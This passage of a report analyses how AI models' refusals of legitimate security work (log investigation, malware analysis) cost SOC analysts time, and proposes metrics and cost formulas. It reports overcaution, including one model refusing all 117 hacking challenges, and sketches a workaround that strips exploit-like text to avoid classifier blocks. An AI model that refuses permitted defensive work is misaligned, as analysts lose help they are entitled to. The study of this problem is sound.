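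| Model | Refusals in the SOC investigation | Refusals in the hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5** | 5 of 93 | 117 of 117 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 of 93 | 106 of 117 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 0 of 93 | 39 of 117 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 2 of 93 | 5 of 117 |

Fable 5 answered 95.7% of the investigation questions correctly, although a SOC manager who saw only its hacking results would conclude that it was useless for security. Four attempts at the investigation failed, but five included a refusal, so at least one attempt with a refusal still produced the right answer. Accuracy reflects operational cost more closely than the refusal rate does, because it shows what the agent achieved despite the refusals.

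Fable 5's low refusal rate here contrasts with the early complaints from security professionals, possibly because the questions mostly require searching logs rather than taking apart malware or reading exploit code. The exercise is also old and public. Opus 4.8 earned half the points when given the questions but not the logs, so it had probably learned some of the answers in training. An agent that has already learned an answer may never open the material that would have triggered a filter.

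Other tests of skill could provide refusal data if the people running them recorded refusals. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), for example, has 25 incident scenarios with 229 questions, including malware analysis and memory forensics. If refusals aren't recorded separately, they are counted as ordinary failures, and a reader who saw only the success rate would probably blame the model's ability. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, provider interventions ended 73 attempts. Of these, 70 were scored as failures, including 51 on tasks known to be solvable.

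### What simple benchmarks are good for

XSTest and OR-Bench are useful even though they were never meant to imitate a SOC. They are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and they are good at catching regressions, meaning new versions that do worse than old ones. Suppose a model refuses 3% of 962 harmless prompts and its next version refuses 6%. That increase, from about 29 refusals to 58, is much larger than chance would normally produce, and the developer can find it before any customer does. A realistic exercise with 31 questions might easily miss a change of that size.

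The argument is sound for changes that affect all subjects but weaker for a change to a cybersecurity filter. If only 20 of the 962 prompts concern security and the new filter blocks ten of them, the overall refusal rate rises by about one percentage point, which a developer could dismiss as noise. A separate security score would make the jump from 0 to 10 refusals out of 20 obvious. A simple benchmark is therefore much more useful if it reports that score and has enough security prompts to make it reliable. The tester also has to use the same product and type of account as the SOC, or the prompts may not pass through the provider's filter.

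Public prompts become less informative as developers train on them. *RefusalBench* notes that providers now compete openly on over-refusal, which gives them a reason to train on these prompts. A model might learn to answer harmless questions about killing processes without getting better at reading a malicious script.

Realistic tests can also be cheap to run. Kassianik and colleagues spent about $32 on model use and paid lookups for all 93 of Fable 5's attempts, not counting the servers, the log software or their own time. Most of the expense comes from building the exercise and replacing it once models have learned the answers. It makes sense to run a simple benchmark on every new model version and a realistic one less often, perhaps before a SOC changes models.

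### How the benchmarks compare

The table shows which of the seven tests each benchmark meets. It includes Campbell and colleagues' student competition data, which are the only large set here taken from defenders at work. "Partly" means that a benchmark meets a test for only some of its tasks, or meets a weaker form of the test.

| Benchmark | Real work | Real artefacts | Turns and tools | Role and permission | Degraded answers | Harmful counterparts | Consequences |
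|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XSTest** | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| **OR-Bench** | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| **FalseReject** | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **FORTRESS** | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **CyberSecEval 2 false refusal test** | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| **Malicious-code prompt bank** | No | No | No | No | No | Harmful prompts only | No |
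| **Student competition data** | Yes | Unclear | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| **ICML agent framework** | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| **AgentBoundary** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **CyberDualEval** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Misuse only |
| **BOTS version 1** | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

The last column has the fewest entries. CyberDualEval rates how much a proof of concept would help an attacker, but not how much a defender loses without it. BOTS gives some questions more points than others, but competition points don't represent hours of delay or machines lost. No benchmark in the table records how long a person took to recover from a refusal.

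A good score therefore supports a different conclusion on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a SOC can infer from a good score | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject** | The model answers everyday questions that contain alarming words | Whether it will read malware or an attacker's commands |
| **FORTRESS** | The model can distinguish harmful from harmless questions about weapons and terrorism | Whether it can do so for malicious code |
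| **CyberSecEval 2 false refusal test** | The model answers short, ambiguous security questions | Whether it keeps helping once a case fills with evidence |
| **Malicious-code prompt bank** | The model refuses to write malware | Whether it also refuses defenders |
| **Student competition data** | The model helps students who are defending live systems | Whether professionals with harder cases would get usable answers |
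| **ICML agent framework** | The agent can find flaws in practice websites and isn't put off by a real organisation's address | Whether it would help investigate an attack |
| **AgentBoundary** | The agent acts on actual permission more than on appearances | Whether real logs and malware would trigger a filter |
| **CyberDualEval** | The model explains flaws and gives low-risk demonstrations, but withholds more dangerous ones | Whether it helps during an incident, and what an analyst gets after a fallback |
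| **BOTS version 1** | The agent can complete a log investigation despite any refusals | Whether it would do as well on a new attack, or with malware to take apart |

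## What does research on security operations centres show about errors and workload?

Benchmarks don't record how a refusal affects the rest of an analyst's shift. Researchers have long studied a similar problem, the effect of false alarms on the people who have to check them, and several of their measures suit refusals well. The claim that overloaded analysts miss attacks is harder to apply to refusals, because much of the evidence for it is opinion or assumption.

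### Why accurate tools produce mostly false alarms

Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detection tool can produce mostly false alarms, as Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The argument uses three quantities:

- the base rate *b*, the share of events that belong to attacks
- the detection rate *d*, the share of attack events that the tool flags
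- the false alarm rate *f*, the share of harmless events that the tool flags.

Out of N events, b × N belong to attacks, and the tool flags d × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N events are harmless, and the tool flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts cancels N:

share of alerts that are real = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Axelsson's example is a small network that records 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detection tool catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises two real alerts and about 100 false alarms, so only 2% of its alerts are real. For two-thirds of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000. The detection rate matters much less. At that lower false alarm rate, 58% of alerts would still be real if the tool caught only 70% of intrusions.

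In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Its nine-person security operations centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though software handled some of them automatically from 2020. About 0.01% of the alerts were linked to successful attacks.

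At that rate, an agent that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time and miss every real attack. Accuracy across all alerts is therefore a very poor measure of the harm from refusals, because it would hardly change even if refusals caused an agent to dismiss every real attack.

Counting alerts instead of attacks can also overstate the harm from analysts' errors. In November 2021, an attacker broke into one of the centre's database servers and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. The server set off more than 1,000 alerts. An analyst could have misjudged hundreds of them and still caught the attack, so evaluators should count missed attacks rather than misjudged alerts. They should also exclude attacks that the alerts could never have revealed. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts couldn't have exposed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period, however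 much time the analysts had.

### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives* (2022) comes from one person, a lead analyst at a British security company. The researchers surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, but their estimates of how often varied widely. One said one in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

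Most of the 99% weren't mistakes by the tools. The interviewees distinguished alerts raised in error from what one of them called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects something the organisation has a legitimate reason for. For example, a tool may flag every computer with an outdated version of Java at a company that needs that version for old software, and someone still has to look at each alert. An example of an error is a rule meant to catch attacks on databases that fired whenever a furniture seller sold a "drop table", because the name is also a database command. Better detection would fix the furniture alert but not the Java alerts. At the supercomputing centre, benign triggers made up 49% of alerts, and failed attacks made up at least another 27%.

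Evaluators similarly need to distinguish refusals that are errors from refusals that policy requires. If they ask analysts how often a model "wrongly" refuses, the answers will probably mix the two.

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that its interviewees didn't regard false positives as a major problem, a finding that Alahmadi and colleagues set out to explain. It also found that managers and analysts disagreed about how their own SOCs worked, so a manager's estimate of the hours lost to refusals is weak evidence unless logs support it.

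### Do overloaded analysts miss more attacks?

Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. This expectation came from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had tested it in computer security.

Alahmadi and colleagues warn that constant false alarms can make analysts stop responding, citing the American retailer Target as an example. In 2013, Target's new detection tool spotted malware that was stealing customers' card details. Its SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The researchers suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the tool. That is plausible, but the case doesn't show that false alarms caused the scepticism, or that fewer of them would have changed the outcome.

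*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, the 2026 survey of research on alert fatigue, defines the problem with three quantities.

| Quantity | Definition | Example from an invented shift |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | Share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious | 24 of 480, or 5% |
| **Uninvestigated rate** | Share of all alerts on which nobody reaches a decision | 60 of 500, or 12% |
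| **Decline in decision quality** | Analysts' accuracy at the start of the shift minus their accuracy later on | 92% − 85%, or 7 percentage points |

Under this definition, alert fatigue begins when at least one of the three passes a limit suited to the particular SOC. The false positive rate here describes the analysts' decisions, unlike Axelsson's false alarm rate, which describes the tool.

The uninvestigated rate would not capture one of the worst effects of a refusal. In the web server example, the analyst closed the alert after a classifier block. Closing it was a decision, so the rate would stay the same even though the SOC had missed a real attack. An evaluator would need a separate count of alerts that analysts closed after a refusal.

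The decline in decision quality has the weakest support of the three. The survey's evidence for it comes from Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews and practitioners' reports, not from measurements of analysts' accuracy from hour to hour. To measure that accuracy, a SOC would have to know which of its alerts were real, including the ones its analysts misjudged.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) is closer to a direct test. Volunteers recruited at a university, many of them from security courses, played junior analysts and judged 50 alerts each. Every alert concerned "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities sooner than anyone could travel between them. False alarms made up 50% of the alerts for a group of 25 people and 86% for a group of 26.

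| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Real attacks escalated, mean** | 78% | 69% |
| **Real attacks escalated, median** | 83% | 86% |
| **Escalated alerts that were real, mean** | 80% | 42% |
| **Time to judge all the alerts, median** | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The groups didn't differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught. This is only weak evidence that false alarms do no harm, because each person in the second group saw just seven real attacks, so one more miss would lower that person's score by 14 percentage points.

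The fall from 80% to 42% did reach statistical significance, and the researchers concluded that more false alarms make analysts less precise. But the base-rate formula accounts for the whole fall, if we treat the analyst as the detection tool. People in the first group escalated 78% of real attacks. For 80% of their escalations to be real, they must also have escalated about 19.5% of the false alarms. If the second group had behaved in exactly the same way, with real attacks making up 14% of its alerts, the share of its escalations that were real would have been

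(0.14 × 0.78) ÷ (0.14 × 0.78 + 0.86 × 0.195) ≈ 0.39.

The actual mean was 42%. The second group judged false alarms about as accurately as the first but saw far more of them, so it had more chances to misjudge them. An evaluator could make the same mistake with refusals by comparing two weeks with different shares of real alerts.

The mix of alerts may also explain the extra time. The first group averaged 15.6 seconds per alert and the second 21.4. If people needed 24 seconds to judge a false alarm and 8 to recognise a real attack, the mix alone would produce roughly these averages. The researchers write that they still need to compare the two kinds of decision.

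The experiment also didn't overload anyone. Both groups judged the same number of alerts, finished within an hour and rated the task about equally demanding, so the experiment tested the effect of the mix of alerts rather than the amount of work. The paper cites a 2018 study by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer, with a clear effect when 99% of messages were harmless. Real SOCs are closer to that condition, so false alarms may well cause missed attacks there, but the cause would again be the rarity of attacks rather than workload.

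*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) reports that showing analysts misleading confidence scores significantly increases missed attacks. The study used simulated analysts who followed fixed rules. With the basic display, they escalated alerts scoring at least 0.5, and with the misleading display, they escalated only those scoring at least 0.7. A higher cut-off can never catch more attacks, so these rules determined the direction of the result. A simulation of refusals would have the same flaw if it assumed that a refused analyst closes the alert.

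Security analysts misjudge some alarms even when no refusal is involved. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases drawn from their own alerts. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. A study of refusals therefore needs a comparison group without them, because an evaluator who found that analysts misjudged 17% of cases after a refusal might otherwise blame the refusals, even though these analysts had the same error rate without any.

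A refusal might leave an analyst's verdict unchanged but prevent them from learning how the attacker got in, which the team needs to know to contain the attack. Evaluators should therefore score both the verdict and the analyst's explanation of the case. They shouldn't rely on analysts to judge their own understanding, because Moosmann and colleagues found that neither confidence nor expertise predicted who would explain a case correctly.

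*SAIBERSOC* (2020) offers a better way to measure missed attacks. It injects synthetic attacks into a SOC's alerts, so the evaluator knows the right answers, and it scores how well analysts identify an attack separately from how well they investigate it. Its test compares two set-ups that differ only in how many irrelevant alerts they show. The hypothesis was that the extra alerts would harm identification but not investigation. Refusals would probably harm investigation but not identification, since analysts tend to consult a model after they have noticed something, so a study that scored only identification could miss most of the harm.

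### How SOCs reduce false alarms

SOCs can respond to false alarms by ranking alerts so that analysts see the most suspicious ones first. In risk-based alerting, a SOC combines the evidence about a machine or user instead of judging each alert alone. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data might each be harmless, but together on one machine in one day they suggest that malware is stealing files.

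Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested risk-based alerting on eight sets of alerts. They scored each alert on its severity, how many other alerts occurred nearby, how varied those were, how rare the alert type was, and whether it appeared at irregular times. The combined score ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. In the set with the smallest share of real alerts, 44 of 9,186 were real. An analyst who read only the top 10% of that set would have seen 43 of the real alerts with the combined score, but an average of 28.6 with severity alone.

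These results suggest that the harm from an hour lost to refusals depends heavily on which alerts go unread. Suppose a team normally reads all 9,186 alerts, but refusals take up enough time that it skips 100 from the lower 90% of the list. If the list is ranked by the combined score, that part contains one real alert, so the team skips 0.01 real alerts on average. If it is ranked by severity alone, that part contains about 15, and the team skips 0.19. The same refusals would therefore make a team that ranks by severity alone miss about fifteen times as many real alerts.

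The benefit would probably be smaller in practice. The best ranking uses alerts that arrive after the one it is scoring, so a one-hour window means waiting half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average fell from 92% to 75%, barely better than ranking by severity. A SOC that needs to stop an attacker within minutes would gain little. Only one of the eight sets came from a real company network, and its attack was simulated. Even the set with the smallest share of real alerts had about 50 times the share found at the supercomputing centre. The researchers inferred the effect on fatigue from the shorter list, without testing any analysts.

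A SOC can also reduce its workload by writing better detection rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules caused significantly more work if they relied on indirect signs of an attack, repeated the same alert without limit, or did not distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. A SOC that applied the study's design principles reduced its workload without losing coverage.

The maintainer of a noisy detection rule often adds an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a particular circumstance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

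One of the rules raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for handling backup copies of files. Ransomware loads this component just before it encrypts a disk, but ordinary backup software loads it too. Over the years, maintainers added 27 exclusions to the rule. In October 2022, they excluded every program in the standard Program Files folders and left a comment in which they asked users to replace this exclusion with the specific programs they needed. The broad exclusion was still in the rule more than three years later.

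Each exclusion may have been sensible when someone added it. But Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that analysts usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alert that would have prompted a review. This explanation fits the data, but they didn't test it. They also found that exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only protection against a technique as on rules with backups, though only 71 exclusions were on rules without backups.

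In the study, 64.1% of exclusions based on a file's location or name would apply to any program with the right filename, which an attacker could choose without special access. This is a real danger to a SOC, but it hasn't been measured. The study didn't look at any organisation's own rules or find an attack that had escaped detection because of an exclusion.

### What carries over to refusals, and what doesn't

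Refusals and false alarms both take up an analyst's time while other alerts wait, and the effect on the queue depends on alert arrivals and staffing in the same way. An evaluator can therefore use the methods from false-alarm studies to measure the time lost to refusals, but cannot reuse the times those studies measured. The 21.4 seconds that volunteers spent on an impossible-travel alert cannot be used to estimate how long someone needs to decode a script after a model has refused to do it.

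Workarounds probably carry over too, and they may be just as hard to notice as exclusions. Suppose a classifier keeps blocking a SOC's agent, and the agent's developer adds a step that removes anything resembling exploit code from logs before they reach the model. The blocks stop, but the model can no longer explain how the attacker got in. Nobody has a reason to remove the step, because the refusals that led to it have disappeared.

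People can develop the same kind of habit. A team that gets three refusals in a week may start analysing every script by hand. Suppose it handles five scripts a week, manual analysis adds 40 minutes to each, and the provider fixes the filter the next day. If the habit lasts three months, the team will waste about 43 hours with no further refusals. We don't know how long such habits last. An evaluator could check whether analysts resume asking a model about malware after an update reduces its blocks.

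Evidence that false alarms make people ignore warnings can't show that a model's refusals make them miss attacks. An analyst who stops trusting a detection tool may ignore a warning about a real attack, but one who stops trusting a model stops asking it questions. That does harm only if the model would have given a useful answer, and it could sometimes help, because the analyst no longer accepts the model's mistakes.

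An open refusal is also much easier to recognise than a false alarm. A false alarm looks like a real alert until someone checks it, and checking it is most of the work it creates. A person who sees a refusal knows at once that the model hasn't helped and can look for another way to do the work. The base-rate problem doesn't arise, because the refusal doesn't add another alert to judge. The exceptions are degraded answers, where the analyst has to work out whether something is missing, and refusals that an agent doesn't report.

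On the other hand, refusals interrupt work that someone has already judged worth doing. False alarms concern harmless activity by definition, but a model is more likely to refuse when a case is full of exploit code and malware, and such a case is more likely to be a real attack. Suppose 1% of the alerts that reach an investigator are real. The model refuses at least one request in 20% of the real cases and in 1% of the harmless ones. The base-rate formula then gives the share of refusal-affected cases that are real:

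(0.01 × 0.20) ÷ (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.17.

With the invented rates used here, real attacks make up 1% of all cases but 17% of those with a refusal. An evaluator who valued each lost minute at the shift's average would therefore badly underestimate the operational cost. The student competition data are consistent with this, since models refused malware analysis far more often than log analysis.

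### Which SOC measures can an evaluator borrow?

The most useful measures follow a case to its outcome and are precise enough to show the effect of a refusal. The total length of an investigation is usually too coarse. Yang and colleagues found that the supercomputing centre detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but investigations lasted 53 days on average. Three hours lost to a refusal would be hard to detect in that average, so an evaluator should record the time people spend working on a case and measure the time to containment separately.

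| SOC measure | How to use it for refusals | What needs fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Working time per alert** | Compare similar cases with and without a refusal | How long analysts take to recover, and to pick up the case again |
| **Uninvestigated rate** | Compare shifts with many and few refusals | How often analysts or agents close an alert because of a refusal |
| **Injected attacks missed** | Count by attack, and score identification and investigation separately | Whether refusals cause any additional misses |
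| **Correct explanations** | Check whether the analyst found the actual cause | How much a refusal or degraded answer reduces understanding |
| **Decline in decision quality over a shift** | Use only with alerts whose true answers are known | Whether the decline occurs at all, and whether refusals make it worse |
| **Share of alerts that are real** | Estimate which alerts go unread when refusals take up time | How often refusals fall on real attacks |
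| **Exclusions still in force** | Keep a dated list of workarounds and review it after each model update | How long workarounds last once the model has stopped refusing |

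## Which metrics turn refusals into operational cost?

Much of the practical advice on refusals only covers counting them. Cisco Talos tells security leaders to start by auditing their refusal rate, which it describes as the most direct way to quantify the "safety penalty", its term for the cost to defenders. A SOC that followed this advice still wouldn't know what its analysts did after each refusal, how long that took, or whether the refusal changed the outcome of the case.

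Published work gives a false refusal rate and its breakdown by task. Campbell and colleagues want evaluators to report operational impact as well, but they give no formula for it. The closest formula is in *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether language models pay for themselves. It adds up analysts' time across tasks and severity levels, including time spent redoing work that a model got wrong. The formula has no term for refusals, but it is easy to adapt.

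The measures of recovery time, abandoned tasks and quality lost after a fallback are new proposals, not established standards. The expected-cost formula that combines refusal rates with recovery paths is also a new proposal.

### One refusal, followed to the end

In the web server example, suppose the analyst asks a model what the decoded script does.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| **02:00** | A classifier blocks the request |
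| **02:03** | The analyst rewords it, and the classifier blocks it again |
| **02:05** | The analyst opens a second model and explains the case from the beginning |
| **02:15** | The second model replies that the script downloads and runs a program, but not which file it changes |
| **02:25** | The analyst notices the gap and starts decoding the script by hand |
| **03:25** | The analyst finds the file |
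| **03:30** | The team disconnects the server |

The analyst used three recovery paths on this one task: asking again, switching models and working by hand. Anthropic offers the first two to users of its apps, though it warns in its developer documentation that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. The remaining path is to give up, which the analyst could have done at any point by closing the alert.

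An evaluator should record each task under the path that ended it and assign all the time spent on the task to that path. For example, a task that involved a retry and a switch but ended with work by hand should count only as work by hand. Counting it under all three paths would make the shares add up to more than 100% and count the same time three times.

Suppose a direct answer at 02:00 would have taken ten minutes to read and check. The analyst got a usable result at 03:25 instead of 02:10, so the refusals added 75 minutes of work. They may have delayed containment by less. If the team could have disconnected the server at 02:15 instead of 03:30, the refusals delayed containment by 75 minutes as well. But if the only manager who could approve the disconnection was unreachable until 03:00, the server would have stayed connected until then anyway, and the refusals delayed containment by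 only 30 minutes.

### Seven measures

| Measure | Formula | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **False refusal rate by task and severity** | Legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests, within one task type and severity level | Published, except for the split by severity |
| **Recovery time** | Time of the first usable result − time of the first refusal | New |
| **Share of tasks abandoned** | Refused tasks that never got a usable result in time ÷ all refused tasks | New, but similar to the uninvestigated rate for alerts |
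| **Quality loss after fallback** | First model's score − fallback model's score, on the same tasks | New use of ordinary test scores |
| **Added analyst minutes** | Working time on the task − expected working time without the refusal | Adapted from Casoria and colleagues |
| **Added time to contain** | Time to contain − expected time to contain without the refusal | Adapted from a standard SOC measure |
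| **Added missed detections** | Real attacks × (share missed with refusals − share missed without) | Adapted from tests that inject attacks |

For all seven, a reworded or repeated request counts as part of the original one.

The **false refusal rate** needs to be split by severity because serious alerts are rare, so refusals on them barely change the overall rate. Suppose a SOC sends 1,000 requests about low-severity alerts, of which the model refuses 10, and 20 requests about high-severity alerts, of which it refuses 6. The overall rate is 1.6%, but the rate for high-severity alerts is 30%.

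**Recovery time** varies widely because an automatic fallback takes seconds and manual decoding takes an hour or more. If eight refused tasks recover in 2 minutes each and two take 90 minutes each, the mean is about 20 minutes, which isn't close to any task's recovery time. The median and the time taken by the slowest tenth are more informative.

Mean recovery time can also fall because analysts abandon hard tasks, which then have no recovery time to count. If the analysts in that example give up on the two hard tasks, the mean falls to 2 minutes. The **share of tasks abandoned** should therefore be reported alongside the mean.

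A result that arrives too late should also count as abandoned. An accurate explanation of a ransomware script is of little use to a SOC once the disks are encrypted. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, similarly counts an alert as expired if it is still unresolved when the simulation ends and the window for acting on it has passed. The evaluator should set the deadline for each type of task before looking at the results.

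**Quality loss after fallback** can be negative. When Kassianik and colleagues gave models the Splunk investigation exercise, Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points and Fable 5 earned 88.4%. On this evidence, a SOC whose requests fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would have lost no quality. But the comparison probably makes Opus 4.8, the older model, look better than it is, because it still earned half the points without the logs, while Fable 5 earned only 14.6%.

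Another difficulty is that the first model never answered the tasks it refused. An evaluator can compare the two models on similar tasks that both answered, but the refused tasks may be harder. If the SOC has access to a version of the first model with looser safeguards, using that version gives a better comparison. The evaluator also has to know which model wrote each reply. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, the institute's testing tool Inspect records this.

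Test scores that leave out refused tasks don't measure how much work a model gets done for a SOC. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for agents, calculates its pass rate only over runs that returned a valid decision, which isolates skill. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, its pass rate calculated this way is 90%, but the SOC still lacks a correct answer to 46 questions.

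### A refusal costs no more than the help was worth

**Added analyst minutes** depend on how much time the model would have saved. In Casoria and colleagues' model, a task that takes T minutes by hand takes an analyst with a language model, on average,

T × (a × s + (1 − a) × (1 + w)) minutes,

where a is the chance that the model's answer is correct, s is the fraction of the manual time the analyst still needs when it is, and w is the time wasted on a wrong answer, as a fraction of the manual time. After a wrong answer, the analyst does the whole task by hand. In the researchers' cautious scenario, w equals s, because the analyst discovers the mistake only at the end.

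The table applies this to an alert that takes 60 minutes by hand. The first and last rows use values from the paper, and the middle row is invented.

| Model | Correct answers | Time needed when correct | Average minutes with the model | Minutes lost if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate, modest time saving** | 92% | 75% | 49.8 | 10.2 |
| **Accurate, large time saving** | 92% | 10% | 10.8 | 49.2 |
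| **Inaccurate, modest time saving** | 45% | 75% | 78.0 | −18.0 |

Any time spent on the refused request itself is extra. The same refusal adds about 10 minutes of work in the first row and 49 in the second. In the third it saves time, because the analyst avoids an answer that would probably have been wrong. An evaluator who counted the full hour of manual work as time lost to every refusal would overstate the loss in all three rows.

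The 75% comes from studies in which analysts with AI help worked roughly 22–30% faster. It may be too pessimistic for current models on some tasks, since Hugging Face's agents did in hours what the company said would usually take days. The accuracy figures come largely from multiple-choice tests, which are weak predictors of performance on a live case. The 60 minutes comes from operational experience, reviewed by senior practitioners, because most industry figures measure how long an alert stays open rather than how long anyone works on it. A SOC should replace all of these numbers with its own.

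The formula also helps to estimate the time lost to degraded answers. An open refusal resembles a wrong answer that the analyst recognises at once, so w is close to zero and the task takes about 60 minutes. A degraded answer can resemble a wrong answer that the analyst recognises only after working with it. If w is 0.75, the task takes 105 minutes, about 45 minutes longer than with an open refusal.

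### The expected cost over a month

For each type of task, multiply the number of legitimate requests by the false refusal rate, then by the average cost of a refusal. That average weights each recovery path by how often refusals end in it:

expected cost = Σ over task types [ N × F × Σ over paths (p × c) ]

Here N is the number of legitimate requests in the period, F is the false refusal rate, p is the share of refusals that end in a given path, and c is the average cost of that path. The cost can be in minutes, money or missed detections, as long as the evaluator doesn't mix them. If severity matters, each combination of task and severity has its own line.

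The next two tables use only illustrative inputs, for an invented SOC whose analysts send a model 3,000 legitimate requests a month. The first table follows the refused malware-analysis requests.

| Recovery path | Share of refusals | Added minutes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask again** | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| **Switch model** | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| **Work by hand** | 25% | 60 | 15 |
| **Give up** | 5% | 20 | 1 |
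| **Average per refusal** | | | 22 |

The second table adds the other tasks, with the average cost of a refusal worked out in the same way for each.

| Task | Legitimate requests | False refusal rate | Refusals | Average minutes per refusal | Added minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log analysis** | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| **Malware analysis** | 200 | 15% | 30 | 22 | 660 |
| **Containment commands** | 100 | 8% | 8 | 10 | 80 |
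| **Report writing** | 700 | 1% | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| **Total** | 3,000 | 1.8% | 55 | 15.5 | 852 |

The refusals lead to 852 minutes, or 14.2 hours, of lost time a month. That time costs about $1,100 at $78 an hour, Casoria and colleagues' estimate for a mid-level analyst in the US, including benefits. Malware analysis makes up 7% of the requests but 77% of the lost time. Halving the refusals in malware analysis would save five and a half hours a month, compared with 35 minutes for log analysis.

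The shares in the first table won't always hold. If a developer uses Anthropic's automatic retry and the fallback model has reached its usage limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal. This is most likely when many agents are working at once, as they would be during a large incident. Suppose the share of malware refusals that end in a switch falls from 50% to 20%, and the share that end in work by hand rises from 25% to 55%. The average time lost per refusal rises from 22 minutes to 37, with no change in the refusal rate. An evaluator should therefore estimate the shares separately for ordinary days and for incidents.

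The Hugging Face case can't supply them either. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the company's disclosure doesn't show that commercial models generally fail incident responders.

Minutes are a particularly bad measure of the harm from abandoned tasks. In the invented SOC, analysts abandon 1.5 malware tasks a month, which account for only 30 of the 852 minutes but are the most likely to leave an attack undetected. To estimate the added missed detections, the evaluator can use the same formula but replace the minutes with the chance of an extra miss. Suppose one in six abandoned tasks concerns a real attack, and in one in five of those the SOC misses an attack that an answer would have revealed. The result is 1.5 × 1/6 × 1/5 = 0.05 added misses a month, or about 0.6 a year. A few misses from the other paths would raise the figure slightly.

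### Why averages mislead near full workload

Losing fourteen hours a month is minor for a team of analysts in a quiet SOC, but in a busy one, spending a few extra minutes on each alert can delay all those queued behind it.

The simplest model of this is a queue with one analyst. Suppose 9 alerts arrive each hour and each takes 6 minutes on average, so the analyst can handle 10 an hour. The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its handling is

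average time in the system = 1 ÷ (alerts the analyst can handle per hour − alerts arriving per hour).

The average time in the system is 1 ÷ (10 − 9), or 1 hour. If 10% of alerts trigger a refusal that adds 5 minutes, average handling time rises by only half a minute, to 6.5 minutes, and the analyst can handle 60 ÷ 6.5, or about 9.23, alerts an hour. The average time in the system then rises to 1 ÷ (9.23 − 9), or about 4.3 hours.

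The same refusals do far less harm when the analyst has time to spare.

| Alerts per hour | Workload without refusals | Time in the system without refusals | Time in the system with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 50% | 12 minutes | 14 minutes |
| **7** | 70% | 20 minutes | 27 minutes |
| **9** | 90% | 1 hour | 4.3 hours |
| **9.5** | 95% | 2 hours | Grows without limit |

In the last row, alerts arrive faster than the analyst can handle them, so the backlog grows by about two alerts every eight-hour shift. Averaging the refusal delay over four SOCs like these would give a number that does not describe any of them.

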